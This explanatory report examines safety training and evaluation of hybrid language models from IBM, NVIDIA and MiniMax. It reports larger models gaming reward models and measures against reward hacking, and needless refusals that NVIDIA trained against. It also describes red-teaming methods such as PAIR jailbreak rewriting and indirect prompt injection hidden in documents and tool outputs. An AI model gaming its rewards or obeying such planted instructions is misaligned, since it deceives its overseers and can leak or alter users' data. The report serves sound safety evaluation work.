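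AttaQ is IBM's own benchmark. George Kour and colleagues at IBM published it in 2023, with 1,402 questions written to provoke harmful answers. The questions cover explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal information. Higher is better here too, as IBM confirms in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, which contains the company's answers to the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. (The answers need careful reading. IBM gives an AttaQ score of 8.15 in one place and scores between 0.81 and 0.87 in another.)

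The scores for all four models appear in IBM's *Granite-4.0-H-Tiny*, a model card:

| Model | Type | Attention layers | Parameters | SALAD-Bench | AttaQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Transformer | 40 of 40 | 3B | 97.06 | 86.05 |
| H-Micro | Hybrid | 4 of 40 | 3B | 96.28 | 84.44 |
| H-Tiny | Hybrid | 4 of 40 | 7B (1B active) | 97.77 | 86.61 |
| H-Small | Hybrid | 4 of 40 | 32B (9B active) | 97.3 | 86.64 |

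IBM mentions no changes to either benchmark for the hybrids, so the finding for both is "run". But the card omits the grader's name and the number of questions used.

Micro scores 0.78 points higher than H-Micro on SALAD-Bench and 1.61 points higher on AttaQ. On SALAD-Bench, H-Micro gives unsafe answers 3.72% of the time, about a quarter more often than Micro's 2.94%. But the two larger hybrids beat Micro on both tests. H-Tiny does so with only 1 billion active parameters, so having few attention layers doesn't prevent a model from matching the transformer's scores.

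### Could the gap be chance?

A benchmark is a sample of the questions people might ask, and a different sample would give slightly different scores. If each answer counts as either safe or unsafe, the standard error of the gap between two models is:

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' shares of safe answers, and n is the number of questions. For AttaQ, assuming that IBM used all 1,402:

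√[ (0.8605 × 0.1395 + 0.8444 × 0.1556) / 1,402 ] ≈ 0.0134

The standard error is therefore about 1.34 points, and the gap of 1.61 points is only 1.2 times as large. By this calculation, two equally safe models would score at least that far apart almost a quarter of the time.

Whether the SALAD-Bench gap could be chance depends on how many questions IBM asked. With the full 21,000, the standard error is about 0.17 points, and the gap is more than four times that. With 1,000, the standard error is 0.80 points, and the gap could easily be chance. IBM would have needed about 4,200 questions for the gap to reach two standard errors, the usual rough threshold.

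This formula is probably too cautious, because it treats the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. If both answered the same ones, each model is more likely to fail a question that the other fails, and much of the random variation cancels out. The AttaQ gap amounts to about 23 questions, and it would look real if the models' results differed on fewer than about 9% of the questions. At 5%, for example, the standard error would fall to 0.6 points. At 20%, it would be 1.2 points, and the gap would still be unconvincing.

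IBM hasn't put question-by-question results on the card, but outsiders could produce them, since both models' weights and the AttaQ questions are public.

### Two more pairs

IBM released smaller models later in October 2025, again in hybrid and transformer versions. IBM's *Granite 4.0 Nano* (2025) reports that they were trained with the same methods and pipelines as the original models. The scores below come from *granite-4.0-350m*, a copy of IBM's model card posted by Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software. Each gap is the hybrid's score minus the transformer's.

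| Size | SALAD-Bench, transformer | SALAD-Bench, hybrid | Gap | AttaQ, transformer | AttaQ, hybrid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 97.12 | 96.55 | −0.57 | 82.53 | 81.76 | −0.77 |
| 1B | 93.44 | 96.4 | +2.96 | 85.26 | 82.85 | −2.41 |
| 3B (Micro) | 97.06 | 96.28 | −0.78 | 86.05 | 84.44 | −1.61 |

On AttaQ, the hybrid does worse than the transformer in all three pairs, by an average of 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.8 if the three gaps are independent. This is the best evidence in IBM's numbers that its hybrids are slightly less safe than its transformers, but it is suggestive at most. If architecture made no difference, all three gaps would still be in the same direction a quarter of the time.

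SALAD-Bench doesn't support the pattern. At 1B the hybrid scores almost 3 points higher than the transformer, a bigger gap than in either of the transformer's two wins. If IBM used the full 21,000 questions, that gap is about 14 standard errors, so something other than the choice of questions must be moving these scores by several points.

Training may well explain the difference in scores. IBM's *Granite-4.0-H-1B* lists supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and model merging (combining the weights of several models). Two training runs using these methods can produce somewhat different models even when the architecture is identical. IBM reports only one finished model of each kind, so nobody can separate the effect of the Mamba layers from chance variation between runs. Retraining each model a few times would help, though it would take far more computation than rerunning a benchmark.

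SALAD-Bench may also be too easy to show differences between these models. The 350M transformer scores slightly higher on it than the 3B one, but gets only 35% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A model may score well on harmful questions partly because it can't write a useful answer to them.

The two matched models also differ on ordinary tasks, often by much more than on safety, so a gap of about a point on a safety benchmark is unremarkable. H-Micro scores 36.15 on Arena-Hard and Micro scores 25.84, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, H-Micro scores 81.35 and Micro scores 85.45.

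As with AI21's benchmarks, the basic questions are too short to test the Mamba layers much. IBM trained Granite 4.0 on samples of up to 512,000 tokens and checked its performance on tasks of up to 128,000, but neither the announcement nor the model card includes a safety score at such lengths. Comparing the two models shows that a hybrid can refuse plain harmful questions about as often as a similar transformer, but not whether the two would still behave alike after reading a long document.

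### The 0.8 release rule

IBM told Stanford CRFM that a model must average at least 0.8 across the seven AttaQ safety categories, and that it would hold back any model that scored lower until its safety improved. This rule is clearer than AI21's because IBM says what happens when a model fails.

All the Granite 4.0 models pass if the AttaQ scores on the cards are those averages divided by 100. The four original models score between 0.844 and 0.866. The smallest hybrid, H-350M, has the lowest score, 0.818.

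As with AI21's tenets, though, the average can hide a weak category. A model that scored 0.9 in six categories and 0.2 in the seventh would average 0.8 and pass. IBM gave category scores for an older transformer, Granite 3.0 8B, and they were fairly even, from 0.81 for leaks of personal information to 0.87 for deception. The cards for the 4.0 models give only the overall score.

IBM also chose an easy threshold, since every Granite model with a score in these documents passes it. None of the seven categories is specifically about weapons or hacking, although "harmful information" could include both. IBM's answers and the 4.0 documents contain no dangerous-capability tests of the hybrids, so the finding for those tests is "undisclosed".

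### Safety training and red-teaming

IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* gives the fullest account of how IBM teaches Granite to refuse. The company has about 80 policies on sensitive topics. For each one, a team uses a data generator called DiGiT to write questions and model answers for training. The team also tests Granite on the latest safety benchmarks and generates new examples to fill any gaps it finds. A contractor, DataForce, helped IBM collect more safety data.

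This is a sensible way to fix weaknesses, but it may raise scores on the benchmarks IBM uses more than it improves safety elsewhere. IBM Research doesn't say whether AttaQ and SALAD-Bench are among them. IBM told Stanford CRFM that it hadn't measured how much Granite 3's training data overlapped with its capability tests, but that it planned to do so for Granite 4.

The account covers Granite in general and doesn't name a version. For 4.0, Soule and Bergmann say the post-training data included safety and describe a single regimen for both architectures. IBM therefore seems to have given its hybrids the same safety training as its transformers, without adapting it to the Mamba layers.

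On October 7, 2025, IBM also added a default system prompt to H-Tiny's chat template, asking for responses that are "professional, accurate, and safe". The model card's example of using software tools has a different system prompt, which doesn't ask for safe responses. IBM doesn't say whether it measured the safety scores with the default prompt, and anyone trying to reproduce them would need to know which prompt it used.

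IBM has an open-source red-teaming framework called ARES. According to IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, Granite language models undergo both single-shot attacks, which use one prompt, and adaptive multi-turn attacks, which adjust to the model's replies. Both kinds can be used on hybrids as well as transformers if they work only through text. IBM doesn't name a Granite version or give attack success rates there. In the Granite 4.0 announcement, Soule and Bergmann mention "extensive internal testing and red-teaming" but give no results.

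IBM has also paid two outside companies to test for risks. It told Stanford CRFM that it used an automated tool from Robust Intelligence, which belongs to Cisco, and that HiddenLayer manually red-teamed Granite Vision, a model for images and documents. IBM said that it had no control over the results, which earned it a point that AI21 missed. Both companies give their findings to IBM, which included none of them in its answers to CRFM. IBM referred to "select Granite models" and did not confirm that either company tested a 4.0 hybrid.

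### What IBM's assurances cover

IBM often presents Granite 4.0 alongside a record transparency score, an international certificate and a bug bounty. All three are real, but none is a safety test of a hybrid.

IBM mentions the Index's transparency score of 95 out of 100 directly after describing Granite 4.0's hybrid architecture, but the score is for Granite 3.3, a transformer. IBM's answers cover several versions. The risk scores and training costs are for Granite 3.0 8B, the speed test is for 3.1, and the architecture description covers both Granite 3 and Granite 4. The answers therefore include some information about the hybrids, but no safety score for one.

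Like AI21, IBM got some of its points for acknowledging what it doesn't do. It got one for explaining that it doesn't measure risks before safety training, because its tests don't suit base models, and another for stating that it doesn't coordinate with governments on testing Granite after release.

The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks the openness of AI models, lists the Granite 4.0 paper as forthcoming. IBM told the Index that it would publish a technical report on Granite 4 in the summer of 2025. Until the paper appears, readers have to rely mainly on model cards and announcements.

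#### The ISO certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to run its AI work. The firm Schellman audited IBM. The audit covered training, testing and data governance, according to IBM's *Granite 4.0 bets big on small models*. An auditor can check whether a company has a testing procedure and follows it, but the standard doesn't set a maximum rate of harmful answers.

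Soule and Bergmann call the Granite 4.0 models the first open models to receive the certification. In describing its safeguards, IBM more accurately attributes the certificate to the management system for Granite language models. IBM could therefore announce on the day it released the Nano models that they carried the certification.

Soule and Bergmann also say that organisations can confidently use Granite 4.0 "even in high-stakes contexts like highly regulated industries". However, the terms for watsonx, IBM's own service for running such models, state that the service isn't intended for uses the EU AI Act defines as high-risk. IBM quoted these terms to Stanford CRFM. "High-stakes" and "high-risk" don't mean exactly the same thing, but a hospital or bank reading the announcement should also read the terms.

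#### The bug bounty and the 0.03% figure

IBM offers researchers up to $100,000 in total, through the security company HackerOne, for finding ways around Granite's safeguards. According to IBM Research's *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne*, the programme would launch with Granite Guardian switched on. Guardian is a guard model, a separate model that screens prompts and answers. IBM wants attacks that would work against a business using Granite as IBM recommends, and sees little value in jailbreaks that Guardian already stops.

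Rewarding only attacks that get past Guardian is reasonable for a company protecting its customers, but it limits what the bounty can reveal about hybrids. An attack that exploits the Mamba layers would earn no reward if Guardian caught it. IBM's older programme for reporting vulnerabilities wouldn't cover it either, because that programme excludes adversarial attacks. People who download the weights can run Granite without Guardian, so such an attack would matter to them.

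In the same announcement, IBM reports a jailbreak success rate of 0.03% on HarmBench, a widely used red-teaming benchmark. This figure, too, is for Granite and Guardian together, and IBM doesn't name the Granite version. Readers can infer very little about Granite alone from the combined rate. It would be 0.03% if 3% of attacks succeeded against Granite and Guardian stopped 99% of those, or if 30% succeeded and Guardian stopped 99.9%.

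### Granite 4.1 returns to the transformer

IBM dropped the hybrid design in its next generation of language models. Granite 4.1, released on April 29, 2026, consists of three dense transformers with 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters. "Dense" means the model uses all its parameters for every token.

IBM's stated reasons are about performance and fine-tuning, not safety. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* reports that the 8B model consistently matches or beats the 32B hybrid, H-Small, and that its simpler architecture gives customers more flexibility to fine-tune it. IBM credits the improvement to better data and training and doesn't claim that attention layers made the model better.

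In IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs*, the company compares the 8B model with H-Small on ten or so benchmarks, none of them a safety test. On safety, the older hybrid does better:

| Model | Type | SALAD-Bench | AttaQ | Tülu 3 safety average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 Micro (3B) | Transformer | 97.06 | 86.05 | not given |
| Granite 4.0 H-Small (32B) | Hybrid | 97.3 | 86.64 | not given |
| Granite 4.1 3B | Transformer | 93.95 | 81.88 | 66.84 |
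| Granite 4.1 8B | Transformer | 95.80 | 81.19 | 75.57 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | Transformer | 96.41 | 85.76 | 78.19 |

All three new models score below H-Small on both of the older tests. The 8B model is 5.45 points behind on AttaQ and clears IBM's release rule by only 1.19 points, little more than one standard error. The Tülu 3 column averages several safety tests, including jailbreak prompts, that the Allen Institute for AI assembled for its own models. Granite 4.1's much lower scores on these tests suggest that SALAD-Bench and AttaQ are relatively easy. The hybrids might have scored lower on the Tülu 3 tests too, but IBM gave no such scores for 4.0.

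IBM changed the training as well as the architecture, so this table doesn't show that hybrids are safer. IBM's reinforcement learning for Granite 4.1 had four stages: a mixture of subjects such as mathematics and science, general helpfulness, the model's answers about its own identity and limits, and mathematics again. The company doesn't describe any of them as safety training, though the earlier fine-tuning may have included safety examples.

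IBM lists the same number of layers, width and attention heads for *granite-4.1-3b* and Granite 4.0 Micro, both 3B transformers, so they differ mainly in training. The newer model scored 3.11 points lower on SALAD-Bench and 4.17 points lower on AttaQ. Both drops are much larger than the gaps between Micro and H-Micro, which have different architectures but the same training. On these two tests, IBM's training recipe seems to have mattered more than its choice between attention and Mamba-2.

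Part of the drop could come from the test conditions. IBM's example for 4.1 no longer includes a default system prompt asking for safe answers, and IBM doesn't say which prompts it used for either generation's scores. IBM also now recommends running the 4.1 models alongside Granite Guardian, so it may be relying less on the main model's own refusals.

IBM kept the dense design for Granite 4.2, which adds step-by-step reasoning. According to IBM's *granite 4.2 8b*, the last phase of reinforcement learning for these models includes safety, helpfulness and conversation quality.

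## Nemotron: NVIDIA's safety training data, model cards and test results

NVIDIA kept building larger hybrids while IBM went back to transformers. It has published more technical detail on its safety training than AI21 or IBM, including the prompt datasets, the filters and the reward formula. It has published much less about how well the training worked.

NVIDIA's line of hybrids began in 2025 with Nemotron-H and Nemotron Nano 2. Nemotron 3 Nano kept their mix of Mamba-2 and attention but replaced the ordinary feed-forward layers with mixture-of-experts layers. NVIDIA then scaled up the design for Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra. The two Nemotron 3.5 models start from the base versions of 3 Super and 3 Nano.

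| Model | Date | Parameters | Safety examples for fine-tuning | Safety in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Nano | December 2025 | 30B (3B active) | Prompts from four datasets | A reward model trained on good and bad answers |
| 3 Super | March 2026 | 120B (12B active) | About 45,000, in English | Adds exercises on jailbreaks and needless refusals |
| 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550B (55B active) | About 135,000, in seven languages | Adds a teacher model for prompt injection |
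| 3.5 Lightning and 3.5 Super | August and October 2026 | 30B and 120B | Mostly Ultra's, plus weapons and bias | No separate safety teacher |

### From unsafe prompts to safe answers

In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA names four datasets of unsafe prompts. Its own Nemotron Content Safety v2 and Gretel's Safety Alignment v1 cover harmful content, while Harmful Tasks and Red-Team-2K cover common jailbreak techniques. NVIDIA balanced these with harmless prompts, also from Content Safety v2, presumably to keep the model from refusing everything that looks sensitive.

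To produce good answers for training, NVIDIA then put each unsafe prompt inside a "safe prompt wrapper", a template that steers the answer towards a suitable refusal. The template depends on the topic. For prompts about self-harm, for example, it encourages the model to point to a suicide prevention helpline. A content-safety classifier filtered the answers. In supervised fine-tuning, Nano learned to imitate those that passed.

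NVIDIA also filtered data that other models had written. Its audits found that some of these models occasionally sided with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives, so it removed examples containing phrases such as "our nation" or "our party". This filter is crude because it would miss examples that promote a government's views without using such phrases.

As with Enkrypt AI's training of Jamba, none of these steps depends on the architecture.

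### Rewarding refusals and penalising needless ones

After fine-tuning, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and becomes more likely to produce the ones that score well. For safety, the scores came from a reward model, a separate language model that compares two answers. NVIDIA built it from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a much larger transformer.

To teach the reward model about safety, NVIDIA made pairs of answers. For harmful prompts, the better answer was safe and the worse one was unsafe. NVIDIA obtained the unsafe answers by applying jailbreak templates, or by asking directly and keeping the replies that a classifier flagged as harmful. For harmless prompts, the better answer was an ordinary helpful reply and the worse one was a needless refusal made with refusal templates. Five open models generated candidate answers, and NVIDIA randomly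 picked one better and one worse answer per prompt from those that passed the filters.

The trained reward model gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also ranks the pair from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). When the helpfulness scores are equal, the ranking r breaks the tie:

first score = s + (3.5 − r)

second score = s + (r − 3.5)

Suppose someone asks how to kill a frozen process on a Linux computer. One answer explains how, and the other refuses because of the word "kill". If both answers score 3 but the reward model ranks the explanation as better, with r = 2, the explanation's score becomes 4.5 and the refusal's becomes 1.5. Training then makes the explanation more likely.

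Nano generated 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA compared each answer only with the next one, and the last with the first, for a total of 16. Each answer came first in one comparison and second in another, and NVIDIA averaged its two scores. This reduces the effect of any bias toward the first or second answer.

NVIDIA also rewarded short answers, which could affect refusals. Within each group of answers, the shortest gains up to half a point over the longest, and the one with the shortest reasoning gains up to another half a point. A one-line refusal is short and likely to have short reasoning too. A needless refusal can therefore tie with a long, helpful answer that the reward model scored up to one point higher. The reward model may well penalize needless refusals by more than that, since NVIDIA trained it to give them low scores. NVIDIA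 found that the length rule cut verbosity by 30% without reducing accuracy, but it does not report refusal rates before and after the change.

The reward model also received only Nano's final answer, not the reasoning Nano wrote first. Nano could therefore work out a harmful recipe in its reasoning and then decline to give it in the answer, without losing any reward. Users could still read the recipe if the software running the model shows them the reasoning.

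The order of training is another possible weakness. After this stage, NVIDIA ran another round of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program or another model can check, such as mathematics, coding and tool use. It trained on all the tasks together because it had found that training on a single kind often did lasting damage to other abilities. The tasks it lists for Nano don't include safety, so this round could have weakened the model's refusals.

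### Super: choosing how to respond

NVIDIA changed both stages for its next model, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). It kept the four prompt sources and added synthetic prompts meant to elicit needless refusals, demographic bias or copyrighted text. It also covered more kinds of jailbreak, including indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page.

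The main addition is a policy for choosing the type of response to each prompt. NVIDIA bases the choice on the prompt's safety category, other metadata, and the predictions of several small classifiers that detect, for example, self-harm risk or hidden instructions. The model might offer a helpline, refuse with a short explanation, or answer the harmless part of a request and ignore the rest. The last option improves on a plain refusal because someone who asks for a summary of an email containing a malicious instruction should still get the summary.

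For each training example, NVIDIA then generated brief reasoning about why the request might be unsafe and what limits apply, and used that reasoning to generate an answer. This follows deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains models to reason about safety rules before answering. A classifier again removed unsafe answers.

Safety data made up about 45,000 of the more than 7 million examples NVIDIA used to fine-tune Super, or roughly 0.6% if it used each example once. That may be enough, since refusing is easier to learn than software engineering, but NVIDIA doesn't report trying other amounts.

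For Super's reinforcement learning, NVIDIA added two safety tasks to those used for Nano, one to reduce needless refusals and the other to improve resistance to jailbreaks. NVIDIA also moved training with the reward model to the end, so Super's final round included safety tasks, unlike Nano's.

To find difficult jailbreaks, NVIDIA followed PAIR, a published method in which one language model keeps rewriting an attack until it succeeds against another. The target was an early version of Super that had only been through fine-tuning. NVIDIA kept the rewritten prompts that succeeded most often and trained Super to resist them.

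NVIDIA therefore searched for attacks on a hybrid instead of reusing ones that had worked on transformers. But PAIR works only through text, so it wouldn't find an attack that requires access to the hidden state. The prompts also reflect the weaknesses of an early version, and the finished model may have different ones. NVIDIA used the attacks for training, and its account of the method doesn't include their success rate against either version.

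### Ultra: more languages and hidden instructions

For Ultra, NVIDIA translated Super's safety examples into German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the company then translated each translation back into English and discarded those whose meaning had changed too much, about 10–15% per language. The final set has about 45,000 examples in English and 15,000 in each of the other languages.

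This should help with the well-known problem that a model may refuse a request in English but comply in another language. However, the translated prompts cover the same harms as the English datasets, so slurs or scams specific to Japan, for example, would mostly be missing.

NVIDIA also trained a separate version of the model, the agentic safety teacher, to resist prompt injection. In each exercise, a user makes a harmless request that requires the model to use a tool to read text such as a patient's chart notes, a résumé or a support ticket. The text contains a hidden instruction to use a different tool, perhaps to change a record or send data to an outsider. A program checks whether the model makes that tool call.

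To make the attacks harder, NVIDIA had Nemotron 3 Super rewrite each hidden instruction until Nemotron 3 Nano followed it, and included only successful attacks in the training set. Both attacker and target were hybrids, but Nano is much smaller than Ultra, so the attacks that work on Nano may not be the ones most likely to work on Ultra.

The check is strict and takes little compute, because it needs no model to judge the answer. But the program counts an attack as successful only if the model calls the attacker's chosen tool with the attacker's chosen details. A model that called that tool with slightly different details would pass, even if it did similar damage.

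#### Passing the lesson on to Ultra

The teacher is a separate model, so NVIDIA had to transfer what it had learned to Ultra. Ultra wrote its own responses, and the teacher calculated how likely it would have been to choose each token. Leaving aside corrections for training delays, the signal for each token is:

log(teacher's probability) − log(Ultra's probability)

If Ultra assigns a probability of 0.20 to the token that would begin a malicious tool call and the teacher assigns it 0.02, the signal is log(0.02/0.20) ≈ −2.3, so training makes that token less likely. When the teacher's probability for a token is higher than Ultra's, the signal is positive and training makes the token more likely.

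NVIDIA used more than ten such teachers for different skills, and some skills transferred much better than others. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Ultra closed only 17% of the gap between itself and the teacher. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, it outscored the teacher.

NVIDIA says the method works best for choices the model could already have made, such as whether to use a tool. Resisting a hidden instruction is that kind of choice, so this resistance probably transferred fairly well. But none of the 11 benchmarks in NVIDIA's table of transfer results measures prompt injection.

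#### Models that game their rewards

NVIDIA also describes how it tried to stop models from earning rewards without solving the task. In its software engineering exercises, the model had to fix a bug in a copy of a real project. The correct fix might still be in the project's later history, so NVIDIA deleted that history and blocked commands that could download it again. For Super, it blocked commands that could have shut down other programs on the same machine, including the training run.

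NVIDIA observed that larger and more capable models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, scoring well without giving better answers. It built a new reward model from Ultra to reduce the problem, but acknowledges that reward models of this type still have substantial failures. Since reward models also score refusals, a model could learn to give unsafe answers that the reward model scores as safe. NVIDIA doesn't report how often this happened with safety prompts.

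### Nemotron 3.5: weapons data, but no safety teacher

For the 3.5 models, NVIDIA mostly reused Ultra's safety examples. It added some on demographic bias and some on what it calls "dual-risk" CBRNE content. CBRNE covers the CBRN topics that Enkrypt AI tested on Jamba, plus explosives. "Dual-risk" probably refers to information with both legitimate and harmful uses, such as how a pathogen spreads. NVIDIA's descriptions of its earlier safety data don't name this kind of severe harm, although the datasets may have included examples of it.

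This is training data, not a dangerous-capability test, though it may teach a model to be careful with questions about pathogens.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists the teachers NVIDIA used for 3.5 Super. They cover agentic work, reasoning, images, video and "alignment" (here mostly chat quality and human preferences), but none is specifically for safety. For tasks without a teacher, NVIDIA used a frozen copy of the model, which discourages change but can't teach anything new. The fine-tuning data probably still includes prompt injection, since NVIDIA took most of it from Ultra, but 3.5 Super seems to have lacked an equivalent of Ultra's agentic safety teacher.

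Lightning had simpler post-training, with one round of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning and no teacher models. It did learn from 3 Super during pre-training, but from the base model, which had not yet had safety training, so Lightning couldn't have learned Super's refusals that way.

Unlike the earlier models in the table, 3.5 Super can process images and video, so an attacker could put a harmful request in a picture instead of in the text. NVIDIA's description of its image data covers charts, documents, screens and spatial reasoning, but doesn't mention unsafe images.

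### Few results to go with the training

NVIDIA's Nano report includes results on more than twenty benchmarks for the finished model, but no safety score. The main results tables for Super and Ultra cover knowledge, reasoning, agentic work, instruction-following, long documents and languages, also without a safety score. NVIDIA lists much the same areas for 3.5 Super, adding images but not safety. NVIDIA explains how it trained Super to resist jailbreaks, but these results don't show how often jailbreaks succeed.

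NVIDIA could have published results on harmful requests from before and after safety training, which would show whether the training had worked. It published this kind of comparison for another fault, in an experiment that measured how often Nano tried to use a tool it didn't have. A small amount of extra training with DPO, the method Enkrypt AI used on Jamba, cut the rate from 8.33% to 0.7% on a set of difficult science questions. NVIDIA left this step out of the released model because reinforcement learning worked about as well.

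Two published scores, both from the factual reliability test AA-Omniscience, are related to safety. Ultra answered 24.1% of the questions correctly, against 46.8% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it was much better at avoiding invented answers, scoring 78.7 against 5.7. On this second measure, Ultra had scored 4.8 after fine-tuning, so nearly all of its final score came from later training, which included rewards for admitting uncertainty.

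The other is TruthfulQA, which AI21 counted as a safety test but NVIDIA lists under common sense. The base versions of 3.5 Super and Lightning, which hadn't yet had any safety training, scored 71.18 and 55.53.

NVIDIA has a company-wide framework for assessing AI risks, but these results don't include a dangerous-capability test. Independent researchers have also tested how Nemotron 3 Nano behaves.

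### The model cards

NVIDIA publishes extended model cards with separate sections on bias, explainability, privacy, and safety and security. These sections consist mostly of short answers to standard questions. The "Safety and Security" section includes questions about what the model is for, whether its use could endanger life, and what restrictions apply to the model and its data. A company can answer most of these questions without testing the model.

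The Nano card lists two datasets for safety evaluation, the Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2 and an internal one. The technical report gives no score on either, so the finding for Nano is "run", based only on NVIDIA's statement. The dataset names also don't show what NVIDIA measured. It could have been how often Nano gave unsafe answers to the prompts or how well it recognised unsafe text, which are different abilities.

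NVIDIA also used Nemotron Content Safety v2 to train Nano, as one of four sources of unsafe prompts and the source of the harmless ones. NVIDIA may have kept separate parts for training and testing, but it doesn't specify in its account of the training which part it used. Even with separate parts, the test prompts would resemble the training prompts in style and topic, so a good score would be weaker evidence than a good score on an unrelated benchmark such as SALAD-Bench.

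The same applies to the later models if NVIDIA tests them on this dataset. NVIDIA kept the original prompt sources for Super, reused Super's examples for Ultra, and reused most of Ultra's for the 3.5 models. Outsiders can compare the public dataset with the training data, most of which NVIDIA has released for Nano, but they can't check the internal dataset this way.

### garak and the guard models

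NVIDIA also makes garak, an open-source scanner for language models that could fill some of these gaps. It sends a model many kinds of attack prompt, such as jailbreaks and attempts to extract private data, and uses automatic detectors to flag failures. Like PAIR, it works only through text, so testers can use it on a hybrid without changes.

NVIDIA credits Leon Derczynski, who created the garak scanner, among the staff responsible for Nano's evaluation, safety and release. Yet the Nano report doesn't mention garak, and the main results for Super and Ultra don't include a garak score. NVIDIA may have used it internally. Because the scanner and the model weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run garak on these models.

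NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety guard models do the same job as IBM's Granite Guardian. The main results don't include a score for a Nemotron hybrid running with one of these guards. That score would help a company that uses both, but it would have the same drawback as IBM's combined jailbreak rate.

NVIDIA doesn't name the classifier that filtered Nano's safe answers, but it could be a guard model trained on the Content Safety dataset, which Shaona Ghosh and colleagues at NVIDIA built for training such models. In that case, the same dataset would have supplied the prompts, influenced which answers were kept and served as the test. Any kind of harm missing from the dataset could go unnoticed at all three stages.

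### Compressed versions

Many users run a compressed version of a model, which stores its numbers less precisely to save memory. In a hybrid, the recurrent layers have a hidden state that can be compressed too, which ordinary transformers lack. NVIDIA's compressed version of Ultra stores this state in 16 bits per number, down from 32. The Olmo team, by contrast, had to store its hybrid's state at higher precision to keep benchmark scores from falling.

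NVIDIA found that some parts of a hybrid model are sensitive to compression. In Nano, the six attention layers were the most sensitive, and the Mamba layers that feed into them were also sensitive, so NVIDIA left both at full precision. In an experiment with Ultra, NVIDIA compressed the Mamba layers along with the experts. The model kept 98% of its original score on the median benchmark with one rounding method, but only 85% with another. NVIDIA suspects that the Mamba layers are sensitive to rounding errors in unusually large numbers. It didn't use that combination in the released model.

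To choose how far to compress Ultra, NVIDIA compared several settings on seven benchmarks covering coding, science, factual knowledge, instruction-following and long documents. Most scores hardly changed, but the strongest compression lowered the score for reasoning over long documents by about 2.4 points. None of the seven was a safety benchmark, so the comparison doesn't show whether compression affects refusals. The drop on long documents suggests looking for such an effect in long conversations.

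### Tests at a million tokens

NVIDIA advertises a context length of one million tokens for the Nemotron 3 models and tests them at that length with RULER, in which the model must find or keep track of items hidden in a long text. NVIDIA also uses AA-LCR, which requires reasoning over long documents, though not at a million tokens. The table compares each Nemotron model with a Qwen model from Alibaba.

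| Nemotron model | Qwen model | RULER at 1M: Nemotron | RULER at 1M: Qwen | AA-LCR: Nemotron | AA-LCR: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Nano | Qwen3-30B (transformer) | 86.34 | 77.50 | 35.85 | 59.00 |
| 3 Super | Qwen3.5-122B (hybrid) | 91.64 | 91.33 | 58.31 | 66.90 |
| 3 Ultra | Qwen3.5-397B (hybrid) | 94.7 | 90.1 | 65.4 | 68.3 |

In every row, Nemotron scores higher than the comparison model on RULER and lower on AA-LCR. The gap is widest for Nano, the only Nemotron model compared with a transformer, but the two models were trained differently, so this doesn't establish that the Mamba layers caused it. The results show that a model can be very good at finding things in a long text and much less good at reasoning about what it has read. Obeying a safety rule given at the start of a long conversation may require both abilities.

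Neither test measures safety. A simple way to measure it would be to put each harmful question from an ordinary content-safety benchmark after 10,000, 250,000 and a million tokens of harmless text. If the model refused less often as the text grew longer, the short version of the benchmark would overstate its safety. Testers could also place a rule at the beginning of the text and check whether the model still follows it at the end. The main results for Nano, Super and Ultra include no such test.

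Nano's long-context reinforcement learning used inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, about a thirtieth of its advertised limit of a million tokens. Its long-document fine-tuning examples averaged 128,000 tokens and went up to 256,000. Super and Ultra had examples of up to about 512,000. NVIDIA doesn't describe any of the long examples as safety training, so refusals at a million tokens probably depend on the models generalising from much shorter prompts.

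Training can weaken a model's abilities at that length, as NVIDIA found with 3.5 Super. After the team trained the base model on software engineering data in 256,000-token sequences, its RULER score at a million tokens fell from 79.9 to 33.5. A short round of training on longer texts raised it to 81.0. NVIDIA caught the drop because it ran RULER at the full length, and it would need a safety test at the same length to catch a similar drop in refusals.

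## MiniMax-01 and MiniMax-M1: harmlessness training in large linear-attention hybrids

Unlike NVIDIA, MiniMax has published a safety score for a hybrid alongside scores for other companies' models. The score appears in *MiniMax-01* (2025), the technical report on MiniMax-Text-01, a language model with 456 billion parameters, of which 45.9 billion are active for each token. Of the model's 80 layers, 10 use full attention, one after every seven layers of "lightning attention", a fast form of linear attention.

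Lightning attention forgets differently from Mamba. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives its update as:

S_t = γS_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

Here S is the hidden state, k and v are the current token's key and value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1, fixed for each attention head. In Mamba-2 this factor varies from token to token. A lightning layer can write an important token into its state more strongly, but can't make that token fade more slowly afterwards. Decay rates also differ between layers, and *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on the model's successor, notes that the earlier layers focus more on nearby text. After a long conversation, the model may therefore depend heavily on its ten full-attention layers to retrieve an operator's opening instruction.

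### Attack prompts and a reward for harmlessness

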